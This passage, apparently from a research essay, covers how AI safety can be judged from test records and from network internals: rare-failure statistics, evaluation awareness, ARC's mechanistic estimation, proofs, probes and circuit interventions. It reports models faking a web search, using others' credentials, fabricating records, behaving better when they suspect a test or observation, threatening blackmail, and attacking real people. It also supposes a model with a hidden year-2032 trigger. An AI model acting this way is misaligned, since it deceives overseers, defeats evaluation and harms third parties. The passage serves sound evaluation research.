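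The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. In one misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind the real product. If the environments had been identical, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

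A record also needs enough detail to apply to new conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. In their example, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a hazard twice in 50,000 decisions. Someone who knows only that it made four errors cannot tell how it would do on a route with more hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

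### Rare triggers

Even if conditions stay the same, tests can miss a fault that only a few inputs trigger. If a fraction f of inputs triggers the fault, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. To illustrate the limits of their method, Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure triggered by one conversation in 10 million. A test of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the system then handles 100 million conversations, the developer should expect about ten such failures.

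The fraction f depends on which inputs people choose as well as on the system. An input that is rare in ordinary use can become common if users discover it and share it. Someone who wants the system to fail needs only one input that causes a failure, and will not choose inputs at random. A bound from random testing therefore does not apply to deliberate attacks.

Evaluators are more likely to find a fault if they test where they expect it. If they know that all the failures occur in a certain 1% of conversations, they can sample only from those. Each test is then a hundred times more likely to trigger the fault, and the same million tests would almost certainly find it. Dividing the measured failure rate by 100 gives the rate in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, called stratified sampling, for future versions of their method. It misses dangerous inputs that lie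 outside the chosen 1%, and those that involve tools no earlier model had, because old conversations contain no examples of those tools in use.

Another option is to search for failures instead of sampling. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gives automated auditing agents large amounts of computing power to do this. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and models that fabricated records without telling the user. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it gives no equivalent of the 3/n bound unless one knows how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

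### Updates

Strictly, an update restarts the count, as it does for self-driving cars, but successive versions of a system usually have a lot in common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better overall, because many kinds were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Eleven kinds changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for 8 of those. The old record was therefore a good guide to whatever stayed the same, but it didn't show which kinds of misbehaviour would change.

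A record of earlier models' behaviour also cannot include a kind of failure that first appears in a new model. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no amount of data on how often its predecessor misbehaved would have predicted it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before release. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only one misbehaviour, and a fairly common one.

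Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that an update has not made a system more dangerous. If the evaluator assumes the worst about the other 10%, no record of the old version, however long, can justify more than 90% confidence in the new one. Higher confidence requires tests of the new version or better evidence about the update. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that make this kind of argument precise. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues infer safety after a change from safe operation before it, given assumptions about how the change improved the system.

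A product can also change without a new model. In the ChatGPT data, the frequency of the typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions, so the data cannot separate changes in the product from changes in how people used it.

### Systems that respond to being tested

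Tests of an ordinary system assume that the same input has the same effect whether or not anyone is testing. Suppose instead that an evaluator is comparing two hypotheses. Either the system is sound, meaning that it behaves well everywhere, or it is test-dependent, meaning that it behaves well only when tested. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the record = odds before × P(record if sound) / P(record if test-dependent).

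If the system recognises every test, a clean record is certain under both hypotheses, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An evaluator who thought a sound system eight times as likely as a test-dependent one will still think so after any number of clean tests.

The tests are still useful because they rule out systems that misbehave openly. Suppose the evaluator started with an 80% probability that the system was sound, 10% that it was test-dependent and 10% that it was openly bad. A long clean record practically eliminates the last possibility, so the probability that the system is sound rises to 89%. But the probability that it is test-dependent also rises, from 10% to 11%.

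A clean record is still some evidence if a test-dependent system sometimes fails to recognise tests. Let r be the probability that such a system recognises a test, and b the probability that it misbehaves in a test it does not recognise. If the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability [1 − (1 − r)b]^n. The table assumes a b of 20%, 300 tests and starting odds of 8 to 1.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a test-dependent system passes all 300 | Odds in favour of a sound system afterwards |
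|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 8.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 55% | 15 to 1 |
| 95% | 5% | 163 to 1 |

A small failure to recognise tests therefore makes a large difference, provided the tests are independent. If all 300 follow one template, the system may recognise all of them or none.

How often the system mistakes real use for a test also matters. If it classifies the same sorts of input as likely tests, and does so equally often in testing and in use, it behaves equally well in both. Its test record is then a fair sample of its behaviour in use. A high rate of such classifications in testing is therefore worrying mainly if the rate in use is lower.

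### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of those from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes about real use involved people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

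These percentages measure what the model can recognise when asked. It raised the subject unprompted much less often. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 26.8% of cases during tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer models appear to consider more often whether they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

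Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. An automated investigator reads the model's internals during simulated conversations, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts met this standard, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair on this point, since awareness could influence a choice by making the model more careful, less careful or merely different.

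### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may consider whether it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, mentioning it and acting on it. Showing that a model acts on its recognition of a test requires an experiment that compares its behaviour in tests and in real use, or changes what it believes about its situation.

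Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. The test record thus made the models look less safe than they were, although the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

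The difference seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that correctly guessed they were meant to respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were meant to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were under evaluation, performance did not change significantly. That result offers limited reassurance, because telling a model about a test it already suspects adds little information. Performance improved substantially when the models were told the correct objective and fell substantially when they were told the wrong one.

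Other experiments found that merely mentioning a test did improve behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task, saying that it was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a low rate of cheating on obvious tests is weaker evidence about the newer model than about the older one.

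*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, also added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias, so the models had probably not been treating the original prompt as a test, since the note would then have given them no new information. Evaluators can check their own tests with the same comparison. If the model's behaviour changes a lot when the note is added, this suggests that it took the original version for real use, at least in part. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the test already or may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

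Researchers can also alter test awareness inside a model. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing it increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a similar result from an Anthropic experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail in a simulated scenario in which it had never done so before. However, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect varies between models. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a test record by a standard amount, or even assume that the record is too favourable.

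A model can also wrongly believe that it is being tested, with serious consequences. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

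### Narrowing the gap between tests and use

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at detecting inconsistencies, and that a test realistic enough for one generation may not be realistic enough for the next.

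*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in a range of open-weight models, awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. A convincing office with believable emails may do little to prevent this awareness if the assistant is assigned a task that nobody would give it.

Tests built from real use avoid much of this problem, since real users supplied the tasks. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. By the argument about equal suspicion, a clean record on these simulated conversations is much better evidence than a clean record on tests that the model recognises 99% of the time. It is not conclusive, since a model could respond to clues that it does not report when asked, and similar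 overall rates do not guarantee that it classifies the same conversations as evaluations.

Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of programming work by OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still find differences that this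 one missed.

Observation in deployment removes the mismatch, at least for the kinds of use that have already occurred. But the failures it reveals happen in actual use, so developers have reason to start with a small release and expand it as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad cite a version of this policy for self-driving cars, by Bishop and colleagues, in which each stretch of safe driving supports a prediction about a limited further stretch. Safeguards make the record harder to interpret. If a monitor brakes and the car stops safely, assessors have to estimate whether it would have crashed otherwise.

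Deployment does not remove every cue about oversight either. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment that gave ten mostly older models a rule to follow in everyday dilemmas. Depending on the model, they followed it 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told their answers might be monitored than when told they would not be. If a deployed system responds to such cues, its record under close supervision is weak evidence of how it will behave under looser supervision.

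## How knowledge of internals yields predictions

Someone who knows how a system works can predict how it will handle inputs that nobody has tried. For example, an engineer who compared the upper limit in Ariane 5's guidance software with the planned trajectory could have predicted the rocket's loss without a test flight.

A prediction based on a system's internals depends on knowing both the mechanism and the inputs it will receive, and it can fail if we are wrong about either. The Ariane engineers understood the mechanism but were wrong about the inputs.

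Whitebox predictions vary in strength. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set. An estimate derived from a system's structure gives the approximate frequency of an outcome. A causal account of a behaviour identifies the conditions that produce it, but usually not how often they occur. A detector trained on a network's activations can signal a behaviour as it happens, but the evidence that its signals are correct comes from past examples, as in a blackbox judgement.

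### Deduction and generalisation

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 essay from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, contrasts two ways of estimating a network's average output. Suppose a network takes strings of n bits, so there are 2^n possible inputs, and a rough calculation from its weights gives an estimate of 0 for the average output. Someone then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A person who relies on sampling concludes that the average is about 1. An estimator that works from structure alone has to return 100/2^n, which is about 8 × 10^−29 for 100-bit inputs, because the hundred results are no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

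This answer looks unreasonable, because if the hundred inputs were random, the sampler's estimate is almost certainly close to the truth. By the 3/n rule, at most about 3% of inputs could give anything else. But the samples show only that the pattern has some reason, not what the reason is. Once the reason is known, such as a final step that always outputs 1, the structural estimator can return 1 as well. The reason matters when it might not hold elsewhere. For example, a network that outputs 1 only when an input looks like a test would also produce a hundred 1s in testing.

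The Alignment Research Center calls such estimators mechanistic. Under the working rule in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, they must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons (single elements of a network) are active together on a hundred sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are active together on others. It may still run the network, and even choose at random which inputs to examine.

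### Proofs

A proof can show what a system does on infinitely many inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. When the list has two numbers, this is the position of the smaller one. The centre's researchers also built a network by hand that always finds this position correctly.

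The hand-built network has two neurons. After it has read both numbers, the first neuron holds b − a and the second holds a − b, with any negative value replaced by 0. The network's first output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which always equals b − a, and its second output is always a − b. The network chooses the position with the larger output, which is the first position exactly when a is smaller than b. This shows that no pair of different numbers can produce an error, whereas an error-free record of any length would only have put an upper limit on the failure rate.

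For a network with finitely many inputs, the simplest way to prove how it behaves is to run it on every one. A network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million inputs, which a computer can check. With ten numbers, there are about 10^18. Understanding the network can shorten the proof. For example, if someone can show that the output depends only on the largest number, only 64 cases need checking.

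Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internals produce its behaviour. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy using 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

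A proof is the most direct route from interpretability to a guarantee, but proofs are hard to extend to large networks. Trained weights contain small variations that follow no pattern, and a proof must allow for the worst-case effect of anything left unexplained. These worst cases compound from step to step, so the final bound may be too loose to be useful. A proof also needs a formal definition of failure, which is easy to write for "picks the wrong position" but not for "gives harmful medical advice".

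### Estimates derived from structure

An estimate can be much more useful than a proof if it does not have to assume the worst. In *Competing with sampling*, a developer wants to know how often a model's output would be catastrophic, as judged by a separate program. Suppose researchers study the model's internals and find that this happens only if three independent conditions hold at once. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold with probability 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18 runs.

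Three million runs is a bare minimum, since a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. With ten million runs for each condition, the estimate would usually be right to within a factor of two. That would still take about 30 billion times fewer runs than waiting for the catastrophe.

So few samples are enough only if the conditions are independent, and the evidence for that has to come from the internals because the samples cannot confirm it. Suppose that whenever one condition holds, each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding too. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−12, a million times higher than the estimate, yet three million runs would almost certainly look the same as if the conditions were independent. Multiplying the failure probabilities of Ariane 5's two guidance computers would likewise have underestimated the chance of both failing,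 because both ran the same software.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that such estimates are always possible in principle. Its matching sampling principle is that one can estimate mechanistically anything one can estimate by sampling, at least as accurately and in about the same computing time, given a suitable explanation of the system's structure.

In symbols, let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c specifies which of many questions is being asked about the network. Averaging 1/ε² sampled outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, for example, this means 10,000 runs. The principle holds that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π, such that

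E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

Here E_c and E_x are averages over questions and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling. The estimator may take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and π may not be much longer than θ. The variable c is needed so that π can't just state the answer, since one explanation then has to work for questions chosen at random.

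An example from the essay shows why this is plausible. A circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because only the first ten bits affect the output, a mechanistic estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it would do only slightly better than sampling. The principle is therefore only that mechanistic estimation can match sampling in general, although the centre expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

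The explanation π need not make sense to a person, because an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. It could be as long and unreadable as the list of weights. Someone who relies on a mechanistic estimate is therefore much like a driver who relies on the engineers' calculations for a bridge. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims at a partial understanding that people can follow. The centre hopes to build π while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself.

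### Results on random networks

So far the method works best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every element of one layer feeds into every element of the next. They set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated the average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

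The method tracks how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of summary statistics. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The calculation starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly. Each layer multiplies its values by the weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The method calculates how the multiplication changes the cumulants and approximates the effect of the function. The first-order cumulant after the last layer is the estimate of the average output.

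In theory, this method is faster than sampling by a factor of n, where n is the width of the network (the number of elements in each layer). One run of the network takes about n² steps, so sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a squared error of ε², while this method takes about n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions between the layers, on average over random weights, and for fairly strict accuracy targets (ε² no larger than about 1/n²). These step counts leave out constant factors, and the proof guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough for its depth.

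They also tested networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true answers. For the same amount of arithmetic, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer would exceed a threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. The typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic would have a 99% chance of producing no such event, and could not distinguish this probability from zero.

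The method in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* uses less arithmetic than sampling, but the paper acknowledges that it is often slower in practice because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

Depth is a more basic problem, as a public contest in 2026 showed. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate each network's average output by any method, within a fixed amount of computation. The networks in the first phase were 256 elements wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks 1,024 elements wide and 16 layers deep so that methods based on cumulants could compete. One contestant, jamesrahenry, describes an informal test in *predicting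 a network without running*, in which formulas and sampling performed almost equally well at the first phase's dimensions.

### Results on trained networks

Trained networks are harder because training creates structure. The cumulant method starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, which is enough when the weights are random. In a trained network, certain higher-order departures can matter much more, and estimating accurately requires information about which ones to track.

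*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an experiment on small trained transformers with one to four layers. The researchers picked words that a model would choose next with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and tried to estimate those probabilities using about 100,000 runs. Their best whitebox method split the last layer's activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This produces 10 billion artificial cases from 100,000 runs, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

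The whitebox method outperformed plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare word more likely and then corrects the result for that bias. Hilton classes importance sampling as blackbox but acknowledges that the line is blurred, because this version used gradients to choose its inputs. Using gradients requires access to the model's internals but no understanding of them.

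Researchers have derived accurate predictions for a few trained networks, all tiny. The smallest network that the Alignment Research Center analyses in detail has 10 weights and no other parameters, and was trained to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It chooses according to whether the difference between its outputs is positive or negative. This difference always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of several regions the inputs fall into. The network would always be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but in the regions where their values matter most, they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same, which happens for about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate was very close to this. Establishing this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands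 of runs.

A 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers was already too complex to analyse one region at a time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to group the cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They have not managed this for a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do (one roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent), but could not use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy. They would consider an estimate as good as sampling a major breakthrough.

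The centre also tests whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. The method adds up the surprise in the facts that had to be checked in the weights and any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. It measures surprise in bits, as the logarithmic score does. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, also in bits. For the 10-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the near-equality of a₀ and a₁. The researchers think this plausibly meets the standard. A list of every region in a deep network would fail, because the number of regions, and so of facts to check, grows exponentially with depth.

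### Objections to the programme

The matching sampling principle is a bold conjecture. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by the centre's executive director, divides the programme into two bets. The director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. The director estimates about a 10% chance of achieving the programme's most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

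David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, has written a series of posts on obstacles to the center's plans. One is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the reasons for that lie in American history. An estimator has to take such facts as given. But an estimator that can take anything as given might also treat "this model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as a fact that needs no explanation, and the analysis would then miss what it was supposed to find.

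*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* replies that the data and the network can be treated differently. Training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the natural world in this way. Researchers can therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as they analyse the network mechanistically. This reply is reasonable for ordinary inputs but weaker for inputs that people have chosen to defeat a safeguard. The essay acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

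Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from reading it than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, access to them would be no more useful than being able to run the network. The Alignment Research Center proposes to get around this by watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, but a company that buys a finished model could not do this.

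An AI agent works in many steps and uses other programs, so an analysis that predicts its behaviour also has to cover those programs and what they return. When an audience member raised a similar point, Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle all of this and called the prospect "scarily ambitious".

None of these objections shows that the principle is false, and the results on random networks show that it holds in at least some cases where sampling had been the obvious choice. But nobody can derive a failure rate from the weights of the models people use now. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of GPT-5.6, whose success rate on randomly generated mathematics problems is easy to measure but currently impossible to calculate from its internals.

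### Accounts of a single behaviour

Knowing how a system produces one behaviour can be valuable even if it yields no failure rate. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another consisted of rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the case.

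The rule correctly described the records. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made these patients low-risk. Accuracy tests had not flagged the problem, and more such tests would not have helped, because the test patients came from the same records and the rule made good predictions about them.

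The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it had learned from the same data and might have picked up the same rule, or similar ones that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up separate contributions from each of a patient's characteristics and from some pairs of them. It was nearly as accurate as the best opaque methods. This model also learned the rule that asthma lowers risk, but doctors could see the rule and correct it.

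The readable rule supported the conditional prediction that, in any hospital, the model would rate a patient with asthma as safer than an otherwise identical patient without it. The rule did not show how many patients would be harmed, and recognising that it was dangerous took a doctor's knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

The same kind of inference could reveal a hidden trigger. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes from the documents it reads that the year is 2032. To see the bad behaviour, testers have to forge documents from 2032 that are convincing enough to trigger it. A researcher who found the internal step that checks the year, and could see what it leads to, would know about the danger without producing such a document. But finding and removing that check would not, by itself, be evidence that the model has no other trigger.

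### Detectors trained on activations

A detector, also called a probe, is a small program that classifies a network's activations. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train the detector to tell the two sets of activations apart. The detector can then monitor the network in use.

A detector supports a weaker inference than a causal account does, because its developers may know only that the activations differed in their examples, not why. The statistics of clean records therefore apply to the detector itself, and a good test result is evidence only about dishonesty similar to that in the test. A detector is not mechanistic under the Alignment Research Center's rule, even though it reads the internals, because relying on it means assuming that new cases resemble old ones.

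The main advantage of a detector that reads a system's internals is that it can respond to signs that do not appear in the output. The chance that a warning is correct depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, and that a detector catches 90% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A flagged answer then has only about a 0.9% chance of being dishonest, because honest answers are far more common. An unflagged answer has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dishonest. The developer cannot treat a flag as proof of dishonesty, but can concentrate human review on the flagged answers, which make up about 1% of the total and contain about 90% of the dishonest ones.

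## How an account of the internals is checked

A whitebox judgement can be no better than the account of the internals behind it. Suppose someone studies an email filter and concludes that one of its parts counts the links in each message, and that the filter marks any message with more than five as spam. This account has to meet four requirements before it can justify relying on the filter.

The account is faithful if the parts it describes cause the output. A part may hold the exact number of links but not affect the output, because no later part uses that number. Someone could still predict the filter's decisions from that part's value, but changing the value would not change the decisions.

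The account is complete if nothing it leaves out would change its predictions. For example, if the filter also lets through everything from a list of approved senders and the account omits this, the account gives the wrong prediction for a message with ten links from an approved sender.

The account is unique if no other account fits equally well. If every test message with more than five links was also long, the filter may be reacting to length rather than the number of links. Both accounts predict the same results for all the test messages, but different results for a short message full of links.

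The account also has to be relevant to the failure the user fears. A correct account of how the filter finds spam does not help someone who worries that the filter sends private messages to its manufacturer.

### Intervening on a part

Researchers test an account's faithfulness by changing a part of the system and checking whether the effect matches the account's prediction. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the account is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. They then repeat the first run, but set the part that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers to its value from the second run. The account predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the account predicts the output correctly.

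To test whether an account is complete, researchers keep the parts and connections it includes, which together are called a circuit, and disable the rest. The result depends on exactly what they keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the circuit's connections with keeping every outgoing connection of its parts. The looser test made circuits appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

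Even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. The company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran similar experiments on smaller models to find out how much such a result shows.

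In one experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that was answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the selected neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

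In another experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from a run in which the model only had to name the country. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France" in this example) to the correct one. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

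It would still be wrong to call these 12 neurons the mechanism. Fewer were usually enough to change the answer, and sometimes one was. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change it. Inserting values from an unrelated question also typically removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Makelov and colleagues. Their edit combined two components, one that tracks a concept but does not affect the output and one that can affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second and changed the answer, although the unmodified network does not connect them.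 The opposite error is also possible, because removing a part that the network uses may change nothing if the network has a backup for it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that defenders of this kind of intervention replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That is a good reply for someone who wants to steer a model, but predicting what the unmodified model will do on new inputs requires knowing the computation it normally uses.

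Interchange tests have a further weakness, because researchers first have to translate between the network's activations and the steps of the supposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, because the translation in effect performed the computation that the account attributes to the network.

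Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem. But there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, so a strict limit may hide real mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the limit.

### Comparison with random networks

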